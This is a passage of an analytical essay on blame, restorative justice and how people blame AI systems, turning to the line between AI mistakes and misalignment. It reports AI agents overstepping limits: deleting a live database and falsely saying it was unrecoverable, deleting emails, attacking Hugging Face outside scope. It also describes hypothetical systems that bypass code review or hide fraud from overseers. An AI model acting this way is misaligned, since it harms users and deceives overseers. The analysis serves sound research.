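Most restorative programmes still exclude some people. Aneurin Bevan University Health Board in Wales found that more than half of its disciplinary investigations over 15 months had ended without any sanction. It then told managers to investigate only when nothing else would do, and cut the number of cases by 71 per cent (Cooper, Teoh and colleagues, *The last resort*, 2024). But managers still consider the employee's intent on the form they fill in before deciding whether to investigate, so the health board still has a culpability line, though it sends far fewer people across it.

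Mersey Care's exception for evidence of a threat looks like a way to avoid judging culpability, since it concerns future danger rather than past guilt. Danger and guilt often coincide, as with a nurse who harms patients on purpose, but not always. A surgeon whose eyesight is failing may be a threat without having done anything wrong. A doctor who deliberately hurt a patient the day before he retired is no longer a threat to anyone at the hospital. A rule based only on danger would remove the surgeon but give no grounds for acting against the doctor, which few patients would accept.

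An airline described by Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues comes closest to doing without a line between acceptable and culpable behavior. After a puzzling flight, the crew can replay it with a representative of the airline and a host from an independent department. Under a written agreement, no disciplinary process or safety investigation will follow. Pilots probably speak more frankly under this agreement than under any promise to punish only the reckless, because they don't have to guess where recklessness begins. The airline may, however, learn of something reckless and be unable to act on it. That may be acceptable for surprises and minor mysteries, but an airline could hardly offer the same guarantee after a fatal crash, and it has to decide beforehand which flights qualify.

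Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022), in *Improving responses to safety incidents*, point out that wrongly excusing people can also prevent repair, a problem some restorative writers call "unjust absolution". They think an organization has reason to pursue sanctions, shared learning and repair, but leave open which sanctions should remain. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues show that an organization need not choose only one, since a restorative process can run during a prosecution and help the practitioner cope with it.

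Whoever decides that a case is suitable for a restorative meeting has already judged that it was probably not malicious or reckless. That judgment often comes before anyone has heard the whole story, and without the independent judge and right of appeal that a fair disciplinary process provides. Dekker's question about who draws the line therefore applies to restorative programmes too. An organization could reduce the risk of a wrong decision by letting either side challenge it, and by reopening the case if the meeting reveals something worse than expected. But reopening a case would mean using what someone said in the meeting against them, and people who know this will say less.

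## How people blame robots and AI systems

A restorative meeting needs someone who can answer for what happened, and a robot or chatbot can't do that the way a nurse or pilot can. People still blame machines, and psychologists have spent about a decade measuring how much. Their experiments grew out of research on how people judge one another, including a well-known finding about the word "intentionally".

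In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent of them said he had helped it intentionally. In a second story, about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers, the figures were 77 per cent for harm and 30 per cent for help.

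This became known as the Knobe effect. Across both stories, participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for the bad side effects and 1.4 points of praise for the good ones. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain the answers about intention. If so, people decide whether someone acted intentionally partly by how much they blame him, which is close to Alicke's idea that people blame first and then interpret the evidence to support that blame.

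Philosophers still disagree about the explanation. Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, divides the proposals into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect is an artifact of hypothetical stories and may not appear in ordinary speech. The two chairmen also acted somewhat differently, since one heard a reason against his plan and overrode it, while the other heard an extra reason in favour.

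An AI agent that deletes a customer's files while carrying out its task resembles the first chairman, at least from the outside. Observers who say it deleted them "intentionally" may mostly be expressing how bad they think the deletion was.

### What the questions measure

Researchers ask several questions about the same event, and the answers need not agree.

| Judgment | Typical question | Why it can differ from blame |
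|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | How wrong was the action? | In a dilemma every option may be wrong, so the agent may not deserve blame |
| Knowledge or foreseeability | Did the agent know, or could it have foreseen, what would happen? | Someone can foresee a harm and have a good excuse |
| Intention or desire | Did the agent mean to do it, or want it? | Careless people deserve blame for harm they never wanted |
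| Causal responsibility | How far did the agent cause the result? | A burst tyre causes a crash without deserving blame |
| Payment | Who should compensate the victim? | A company can owe money although nobody there did wrong |

A headline such as "people blame robots less" could refer to any of these. Studies also differ in how they compare machines with people. Some put a machine in one version of a story and a person in another, while others put both in the same story and ask readers to judge each. Many apparent contradictions in this research come from that difference.

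### Robots in moral dilemmas

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues ran the best-known early experiments. In their story, a train that has lost its brakes is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or an "advanced, state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought it was wrong for the robot to switch the train than for the repairman to do so. Participants blamed the repairman considerably more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching it.

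Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and the clearest confirmations come from the team that discovered the effect. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found it again in three studies, and in a stronger form, with people blaming the robot more for inaction than for action. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, put the original questions to 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. Komatsu and colleagues found that neither the type of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the action was.

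*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military version of the dilemma, also written by Malle's team. A human pilot or an artificial agent can launch a drone strike on a terrorist target and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. In the mine dilemma, by contrast, people blamed the human more for acting. The only result common to both studies is that the choice affected blame more for humans than for artificial agents. Perhaps participants could imagine a pilot's duties to his commanders, or a repairman's horror of killing, but found it harder to imagine a robot having either.

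*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused it, so they do not simply want robots to save the greatest number.

### Cars with two drivers

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examines cars in which a person and a machine share control. One drives, and the other monitors and can override. In some stories, the main driver is correctly staying on course when the second driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in.

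When only the second driver made a mistake, participants blamed humans and machines about equally, with average ratings of 53 and 50, a difference that could easily be chance. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. The gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. For the same failure, the machine's blame rating was 76 when the car that hit the pedestrian was fully autonomous, 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring the car, and 49 when the machine was the monitor. Ratings of the two drivers' competence did not explain this. The gap disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

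Awad and colleagues think their result fits the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry. A rumour soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. One crash is weak evidence, but Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, report that people blame drivers of partially automated cars even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, which puts these drivers in a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

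*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this. It found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. But the study compared a self-driving car with a human driver, so there was no other driver to share the blame. The two findings are compatible if people judge a machine harshly on its own and more leniently beside a human who also failed. A regulator who relied on only one of them would misjudge public opinion.

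Help from a machine can also reduce the blame on the human. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes an experiment in which participants read about drivers with an AI assistant. When the car crashed, participants held the assistant more responsible if it was active than if it was inactive (d = 0.95), and they held the driver less responsible (d = 0.54).

### A robot that knew

None of the car studies separated what the machine did from what it knew. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, separated the two with a story about a farm whose new fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. They told 513 Americans that "Jarvis", who manages the potato fields, was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either a dry season left many local people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer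 and nobody was harmed.

Knowledge mattered far more than any other factor. Participants judged the action wrong if Jarvis knew and not wrong if he didn't, whether he was a person, a company or a robot. They attributed knowledge about equally to all three. Stuart and Kneer suspected people might say a robot "knew" only as a figure of speech, so they also offered "knew" in quotation marks, "had information" and "was aware". Participants didn't favour the more cautious phrases for the robot.

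The story had already stated that Jarvis knew, so people who agreed that the robot knew may simply have been reading carefully. The result is better evidence that once people accept that a machine knows something, they condemn it for acting on that knowledge.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot whose pollution the rain had diluted. Stuart and Kneer call this second result an inverse outcome effect, since people usually assign more blame when the outcome is worse. They favour the explanation that real victims prompt people to look for a human who is answerable, and they worry that a robot trained on human blame could learn to prefer riskier actions. However, the evidence for the effect is weak, because the difference between the two robots was barely significant when the robot knew (p = 0.047) and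 not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

### Judged by outcomes or by intentions

Hidalgo and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They gave 5,904 Americans dozens of scenarios, on subjects from car crashes to biased hiring, and said at random that a human or a machine had acted. They summed up the results in a slogan: people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind it. Condemnation of a machine rises with the harm people perceive, while condemnation of a human rises with harm multiplied by perceived intention. A simplified version, with invented weights and both ratings on a scale of 0 to 10, would be:

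human: condemnation = harm × intention

machine: condemnation = 5 × harm

Suppose the harm is 8. A human who caused it by accident, with an intention of 1, scores 8, and a human who caused it on purpose, with an intention of 9, scores 72. A machine scores 40 either way. People would therefore judge the machine more harshly after an accident and the human more harshly after a deliberate act, which is roughly what Hidalgo and colleagues found. They also found that people judged machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness.

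The slogan can be reconciled with Stuart and Kneer's finding that participants condemned the robot for what it knew and hardly at all for how things turned out, because the two teams mean different things by an outcome. Hidalgo and colleagues compared many different acts, some much more harmful than others. Stuart and Kneer kept the act the same and varied the weather. People can think that a machine that injures someone has done worse than one that prints a rude greeting card, and still ignore differences in outcome caused by the weather.

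They also treated mental states differently. Stuart and Kneer told readers what the robot knew, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues left people to estimate the intention. Those estimates tended to be either high or low for humans, but clustered together for machines. If nearly everyone gives a machine a middling score for intention, those scores can't explain much of the variation in verdicts, even if intention matters to people. So the slogan may partly reflect people's uncertainty about what a machine intends, since they do take a machine's knowledge into account when they are clearly told that it knew.

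### An AI agent told to make money

Most of these studies predate AI agents built on language models, which can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on how people judge such an agent. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts to do so. The 50 participants in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45 on scales from 0 to 100.

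Carro and Lagnado then varied the instruction and swapped the roles in some versions, so that an AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. The table shows the average ratings.

| Instruction | Who instructs and who hacks | Instructor: cause | Instructor: blame | Hacker: cause | Hacker: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make money by hacking" | Human instructs AI | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| "Make money by hacking" | AI instructs human | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
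| "Make money" | Human instructs AI | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| "Make money" | AI instructs human | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

Participants gave an AI that hacked on request 47 points of blame and a human who did the same 87. Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy, since a person can refuse a criminal order and participants may doubt that the AI could. Participants also rated the obedient AI higher for its contribution to the theft (62) than for blame, while the obedient human scored about the same on both. Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between cause and blame ratings in their crash cases, perhaps because neither driver was following anyone's orders.

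Carro and Lagnado also say autonomy explains why blame shifts from the user to the AI when the instruction changes from "make money by hacking" to "make money". But that change also makes the user innocent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from the effect of the user's innocence. In a more informative version, the AI also chose the goal, because it was seeking power. Participants gave it 73 points of blame, almost the same as when it had chosen only the means, so the extra autonomy made no measurable difference once the AI had chosen the crime itself.

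When the story said that the company that developed the AI had skipped its safety tests, or had ignored what they revealed, participants treated the developer as a major cause. They held the user less responsible than before, especially when the user had only asked for money, but judged the AI much the same. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, also lowered the user's blame, from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Carro and Lagnado recruited separate and noticeably older groups for the later experiments, so some of these shifts could reflect who took part.

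### Where the AI's share goes

A court can't make an AI system pay damages, so jurors must assign any blame they would give it to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. After some training in legal fault, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the system itself. They then divided it again without the system, because it is not a legal person.

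Of the participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI in 40 per cent of answers when it had leaked a manuscript and 37 per cent when it had lost a firm's data, but in 16 per cent when a scammer had used it to fake a kidnapping. Carro and Lagnado's participants drew much the same distinction between an AI that chose the crime and one that carried it out for a criminal. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first". Another also blamed an AI for the deletion, but added that it could delete the data only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

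Three participants began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript and then went separate ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first moved the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it. The second divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, so the deployer's share became 40 / 85, or 47 per cent. The third reduced the deployer's share and raised everyone else's, including the victim's.

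Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when the victim or user ends up with some of the AI's share. By the strictest standard, which requires the deployer to absorb the AI's whole share, this happened in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. The figure is 27 per cent if we don't count answers that raised everyone else's share in proportion. The lower figure is better evidence, because someone who scales up the numbers may have no opinion about who should answer for the AI. All the participants received the same instruction between rounds, so some may have changed their answers only because they had second thoughts. Even so, it is worrying that victims can lose compensation because jurors blamed an AI, which can't pay.

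Many people treat who deserves blame and who should pay as separate questions. Nguyen and colleagues summarize research by Gabriel Lima and others in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) also distinguish people's attitudes to blaming a system from their judgments of its designers and users. A person could consistently think it silly to resent a chatbot and still want its maker to pay for the harm it caused.

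### Apparent minds

In psychology, "mind perception" is the degree to which people see something as able to plan and control itself (agency) or to feel pleasure and pain (experience). *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people who perceive more of a mind in an AI blame it more, and Carro and Lagnado add that this perception reduces the responsibility people assign to the human involved. An AI is also convenient to blame because a false accusation does not harm it.

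Shank and DeSanti found a related effect with seven real failures, one of them a passport system that registered an Asian applicant's open eyes as closed. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* reports that telling people how the algorithm worked made them see more of a mind in it, and they then judged the failure more intentional and more wrong. A company that publishes a technical explanation of a failure might therefore increase the blame on its product.

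Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the fault jurors gave the AI was only weakly related to how much agency (ρ = 0.12) or experience (ρ = 0.11) they saw in AI systems, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the jurors were rating the systems they used in daily life, not the one in the story, and two-thirds of them gave those systems no capacity for experience. The researchers had also taught the jurors a legal test for fault, which leaves less room for impressions of a mind to affect their judgments.

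Making a machine more humanlike doesn't always increase the blame on it. Malle and Scheutz varied their robot's appearance and found that people's judgments of the more humanlike robots were closer to their judgments of humans. People were lenient towards a human who did nothing in the mine story, so they should also blame a humanlike robot less for doing nothing. In research on human-machine teams, *Low-rank human-like agents* found that people trusted low-ranking humanlike agents more and blamed them less.

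Language models provide many such cues even without a face. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists emotional expressions, personal opinions and displays of confidence among the cues that lead users to see a model as humanlike. But users who talk about a system as if it had a mind may not believe that it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that people consistently attribute beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none, especially systems that produce language. A participant who agrees that a robot "knew" something may be expressing a considered opinion or following a habit of speech, and Stuart and Kneer's alternative wordings may not have been enough to separate the two.

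### Why the answers reveal little about the machine

The researchers in these experiments told participants what the machine was doing, so participants never had to find out for themselves. Stuart and Kneer's story states that the robot knew about the pollution, and one of Carro and Lagnado's stories states that the AI wanted power. The ratings are evidence of how British and American adults respond to such statements, but not of whether any actual system knows or wants anything. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* similarly separates the question of how people experience a system from whether it is sentient.

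Carro and Lagnado's participants rated how foreseeable the losses were to the AI at 52 points when the user had ordered it to hack the banks, and at 69 when it had chosen hacking itself. Yet an AI that is ordered to hack a bank has at least as much information about what will happen as one that chooses to. The participants seem to have adjusted what the AI could foresee to fit how guilty they thought it was, much as Knobe's participants did with the chairman's intentions.

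For blame, the experiments give some support to the view that an AI system's "fault" is only whatever observers decide to call it, which someone sympathetic to Dekker could take them to prove. The blame given to users fell by nearly half when the researchers merely described the AI as two parts. But what information an AI agent had, like what Julie Thao believed about the bag, doesn't depend on what observers call it, so their disagreement doesn't show that there is no answer. An investigator of a real incident has no story that states what the agent knew, and couldn't find out by surveying the public.

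## Whether the critique reaches the line between AI mistakes and misalignment

AI developers have a practical reason to ask what an agent knew, whether or not anybody deserves blame. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental work. In the paper, misalignment occurs when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". A harmful output is a mistake if the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. An assistant is misaligned if it knowingly gives wrong answers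 that sound confident and satisfy human checkers.

Mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing and more capable systems to reduce them. Greater ability does not cure misalignment, because a more capable system may be better at evading its overseers. If people only chose between the two labels after an accident, the labels would be a poor guide to the remedy the system needs.

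### Definitions with and without knowledge

"Knowingly" has a much broader meaning here than in a criminal court. Under the fuller definition, a system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. For example, a model might reject loan applicants from a minority group because some part of it responds to their group. The model may have no plan and no way of describing the bias, but Shah and colleagues still count its behaviour as misaligned if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the factor. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. A chatbot that jokes about death with a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about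 the funeral.

One of their own examples shows how hard this test is to apply. An AI system took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, which they call a mistake. But the system had probably learned a lot about glue, and a probe might have shown that it represented glue as inedible. The bad advice would then have had an intrinsic reason, even though "mistake" is clearly the natural word for it.

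Other definitions mention goals or tendencies but not knowledge. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, misalignment means that a system's goals, and therefore its behaviour, "deviate from what its developers intended". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) adds the intentions of whoever deploys the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, with the context determining whose intentions count.

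| Source | Whose intention counts | Must the system know? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Developers | Yes, in a very broad sense | Yes |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | Developers | No | No |
| *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* | Developers, deployers or both | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Developers, users, communities or society | No | No |

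Without a knowledge condition, "misaligned" can easily expand to cover everything that goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him, and calls it misaligned because it produced outputs "no one intended". By that standard the glue example would count too, since no one intended it either. OpenAI's safety document for Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, once went further and called the model "misaligned" if it "makes a harmful mistake". Dentosal questioned that passage on the forum LessWrong.

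More useful definitions keep both elements. An AI mistake is a harmful or unwanted action by a system that did not represent it as harmful or unwanted. AI misalignment is a condition in which a system's goals or dispositions lead it to act against what its developers or users intend, even when it has the knowledge to do otherwise. Because a mistake is an event and misalignment is a condition, a misaligned system can also make mistakes, such as misreading a file name.

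### The sceptical argument

Someone who accepts Dekker's account of human error could argue as follows:

1. "Error" and "violation" are labels that people attach to an action after it has gone wrong.
2. "Mistake" and "misalignment" are labels of the same kind.
3. So the distinction between them marks no difference in the AI system.

The conclusion requires a strong reading of the first premise, which Dekker's arguments do not support. Even someone who accepts that reading for nurses and pilots can reject the second premise.

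Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) offers the best material for defending it. He argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, and that people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" unless somebody has fixed the relevant intention beforehand. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it might well have done what people wanted. If Transformers later severely harmed society, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed.

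That is a good argument against judging alignment by consequences, and Großmann uses it that way. He compares the problem to negligence, which the law judges by what was knowable at the time, and he wants people to set the target in advance. He also points out that a misaligned system may do no harm and an aligned one may do harm by accident. Neither could happen if misalignment were only a name for bad results.

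His criticism applies more to Shah and colleagues than to writers who define misalignment by goals, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires harm. If two identical agents deleted identical databases, only the agent whose owner had no backup might count as misaligned. But Shah and colleagues also say that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given input, while assessing the other risks, including mistakes, requires looking at how people are using the system. This claim makes much more sense if misalignment is a condition of the system than if it is a judgment about an outcome.

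### What a goal predicts

Misalignment is more like fragility than guilt. A glass can be fragile while it sits on a shelf, and calling it fragile is a prediction about what will happen if it falls.

Shah and colleagues describe a scenario that works the same way. Developers train a system to write software and reward it according to how many of its proposed changes the company adopts. The system might learn the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting its changes accepted. Both goals fit the rewards it received, but they lead to different behaviour once the developers trust the system, give it more permissions and check it less. A system with the second goal could then slip in a weakness that lets it bypass review, and use it to install large amounts of poor code. Someone who knew which goal the system had learned could have predicted this while every change still looked fine.

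The prediction can be true even if nobody is culpable. The system may not be the sort of thing that can deserve blame, and training can fit several goals equally well even when developers take every reasonable care. Dekker's doubts about whether anyone can define "reasonable care" therefore don't affect the prediction.

### Local rationality without good intent

The new view's own method requires investigators to ask about goals, because the principle of local rationality explains an action partly by what the person was trying to achieve. An investigator who applies the principle to an AI agent may find that it misunderstood the situation, which is a mistake, or that it understood the situation well but was pursuing something nobody had meant it to pursue, which is misalignment. She can make either finding without passing judgment on anyone.

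With people, investigators usually assume the goal. Dekker assumes that people do not come to work to do a bad job, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, help explain why this assumption is useful. In their account, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often allows a reasonable guess at the third. If a nurse wants to help her patient and hangs the wrong bag, she presumably believed it was the right one. With animals, researchers can usually assume a desire for food, safety or a mate. With language models, they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so they can infer very little from the action alone.

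There are good reasons to think most nurses and pilots mean well. They chose the work, colleagues have watched them for years, and a pilot who crashes is likely to die too. Training gives no comparable reason to think an AI system means well, because it rewards outputs that score well, which are not always the outputs developers want. Shah and colleagues cite a model that commented on arguments after users had said whether they liked them. It agreed with the users 80 per cent of the time. They also imagine an AI trader that earns rewards for making money and loses them only when somebody catches it trading on inside information, which in effect rewards undetected fraud. The trader might even come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate. An investigator who assumed it meant well would look for a misunderstanding or a source of pressure, and could easily miss what the training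 had taught it.

Assuming bad intent would be no better. The precautions Shah and colleagues recommend against misalignment, such as restricting what a system can reach and monitoring what it does, make sense before anyone has found the system misaligned. They don't depend on the old view's belief in bad apples, though the phrase Shah and colleagues use for the risk, "The AI is an adversary", sounds like it. Organizations already take such precautions with their own staff, and the official American definition of insider risk quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* covers harm that employees do "wittingly or unwittingly".

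The new view's explanation of accidents also leaves room for an agent's goals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, adopts that explanation: "Agent failures are system failures". On this account, harm results when a model's behaviour combines with its passwords, its tools, untrusted content and the authority people have given it. The model's behaviour is still one of the causes, and explaining that behaviour requires asking what the model was pursuing.

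### Whose intention counts

The second premise is easier to defend when people disagree about what an agent was supposed to do. Someone has to decide whose intention matters, and the published definitions differ on this. An agent that refuses a user's request because its developer has forbidden such requests is aligned with the developer but not with the user. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Großmann adds that a system could aim to satisfy people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. These can conflict even within one person.

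Instructions can also be unclear. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents ordinary requests that concealed a hazard. In one, they asked the agent to tidy a shop's live database by removing everything except five named sets of records. A backup copy of the orders was not on the list. An agent that deletes the backup has followed the instruction exactly, but few shop owners would want that. Agents also do work that nobody requested. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their tasks, reports that the agents created unrequested test and draft files in up to 79 per cent of runs on one type of task. Users would disagree about whether the tests were worth the clutter.

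Such cases show that alignment is relative to a standard, as punctuality is. A train can be late by the public timetable and on time by the driver's, but once somebody says which timetable they mean, whether the train is late is a matter of fact. Woods and colleagues likewise required anyone who calls a human action erroneous to say which standard they are using. The sceptic is right that when instructions are unclear, there may be no fact about whether a system followed them, but this does not apply to clear instructions. Großmann goes further and thinks that human values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself. That is a serious obstacle to aligning a system with "human values", but a much smaller one to telling whether an agent obeyed an order to leave a database alone.

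### Goals as interpretations

A sceptic can also object that nobody has ever observed a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), taking this stance doesn't commit people to any claim about what the system really is. If "it wanted to pass the test" is only a convenient way of talking, perhaps one observer can use it and another can decline to without either being wrong.

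Smith and colleagues accept Dennett's approach but draw a more limited conclusion. On their account, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. They concede that this may not single out one belief. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. But he doesn't believe it is in his hand, and anyone who predicts his behaviour by assuming he does will be wrong. Interpreting a language model is harder, because a change in the prompt can alter what it seems to believe, and it may be playing a role. These difficulties give reason to expect more cases without a definite answer, but some interpretations are still better than others.

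Philosophers disagree about what a system needs in order to have beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett and others hold that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This condition is meant to exclude thermometers. The paper concludes that AI agents built on language models probably have beliefs on the leading theories of this kind. *AI and World Models* (2026), by contrast, calls the assumption that language models have beliefs or desires "wrong".

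The distinction between mistakes and misalignment can survive even if that denial is correct, because it does not require a mind. Suppose that an owner wants a room at 20 degrees and finds that it never gets above 15. Two faults in the thermostat could explain this:

wrong target: set to 15, accurate sensor → heating stops at 15 degrees

wrong reading: set to 20, sensor reads 5 too high → heating stops at 20 − 5 = 15 degrees

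A new sensor would fix the second thermostat but not the first. The owner doesn't have to believe that either one wants anything to tell them apart. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly separates ordinary errors from misaligned behaviour without claiming that AI systems are conscious or evil.

Nobody can read a language model's goal directly, the way they can read a thermostat's setting from its dial. Shah and colleagues admit that even their two kinds of intrinsic reason, bad training inputs and flawed reasoning in the model, may not be clearly separable. It may therefore be very hard to tell whether a model is mistaken or misaligned, and a model may sometimes have a mixture of faults that neither word describes well.

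### One deleted database, three explanations

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. It then told him that he could not recover the data, which was false. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development databases. The separation is sensible whatever caused the deletion, but it does not stop an agent from making false statements.

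An invented case helps distinguish the explanations. A company asks an agent to make a set of software tests pass by morning. The tests fail because of some old customer records. The agent has passwords for the live database and for a practice copy, and the tests happen to pass on an empty database. In each version of the case, the agent sends the same command, which deletes the live database.

| Why the agent sent the command | On Shah and colleagues' definition | On a goal-based definition |
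|---|---|---|
| It misread the name and took the live database for the practice copy | Mistake, unless the model had registered the right name | Mistake |
| It knew the database was live and judged that it had permission | Depends on what produced the judgment | Depends on whether an unintended goal produced the judgment |
| It knew the company had forbidden the deletion and wanted the tests to pass | Misalignment | Misalignment |

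Such misreadings do happen. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) includes a report of an agent that got the location of a user's home directory wrong and deleted it. Dekker's approach is very useful here, because two similar names and a password the agent did not need are as much a trap as two similar infusion bags, and the company should change them. But identifying the trap does not show what the agent would have done if it had read the name correctly, since an agent that misreads a name may also be willing to delete a live database. The broad sense of "know" also causes trouble. The correct name was in the text the agent processed, and a probe might show that part of the model had registered it. Julie Thao had a bright pink label in front of her, but few people would say that she therefore knew what was in the bag.

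In the second version, suppose the company had told the agent to clear out whatever was blocking the tests, and had written elsewhere that changes to live data need approval. The agent might have lost track of the second instruction. A safety director at Meta gave that explanation after an agent deleted her emails, saying it had dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it summarized their conversation. If so, the agent did not represent the deletion as unwanted, and it made a mistake. Or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks so heavily that it reads any unclear instruction as permission to finish. It would then treat the deletion as allowed but still have a disposition that nobody intended. Dekker would rightly warn that after the loss everyone will find the instructions clearer than they were. That doesn't settle whether the agent would have read the same instructions as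 permission if deleting the data had not helped it finish.

For the third version, a defender of the new view could compare the agent to a British Rail shunter who knew the rule about moving wagons but broke it because the coupling was too short. The comparison has some basis in fact. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Großmann quotes one agent as noting that the attack was "outside intended scope", then arguing for continuing because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. A shunter might have given similar reasons, so knowingly breaking a rule is weak evidence of a bad goal. A definition based on knowledge alone could class a well-meant workaround as misalignment if it happened to cause harm.

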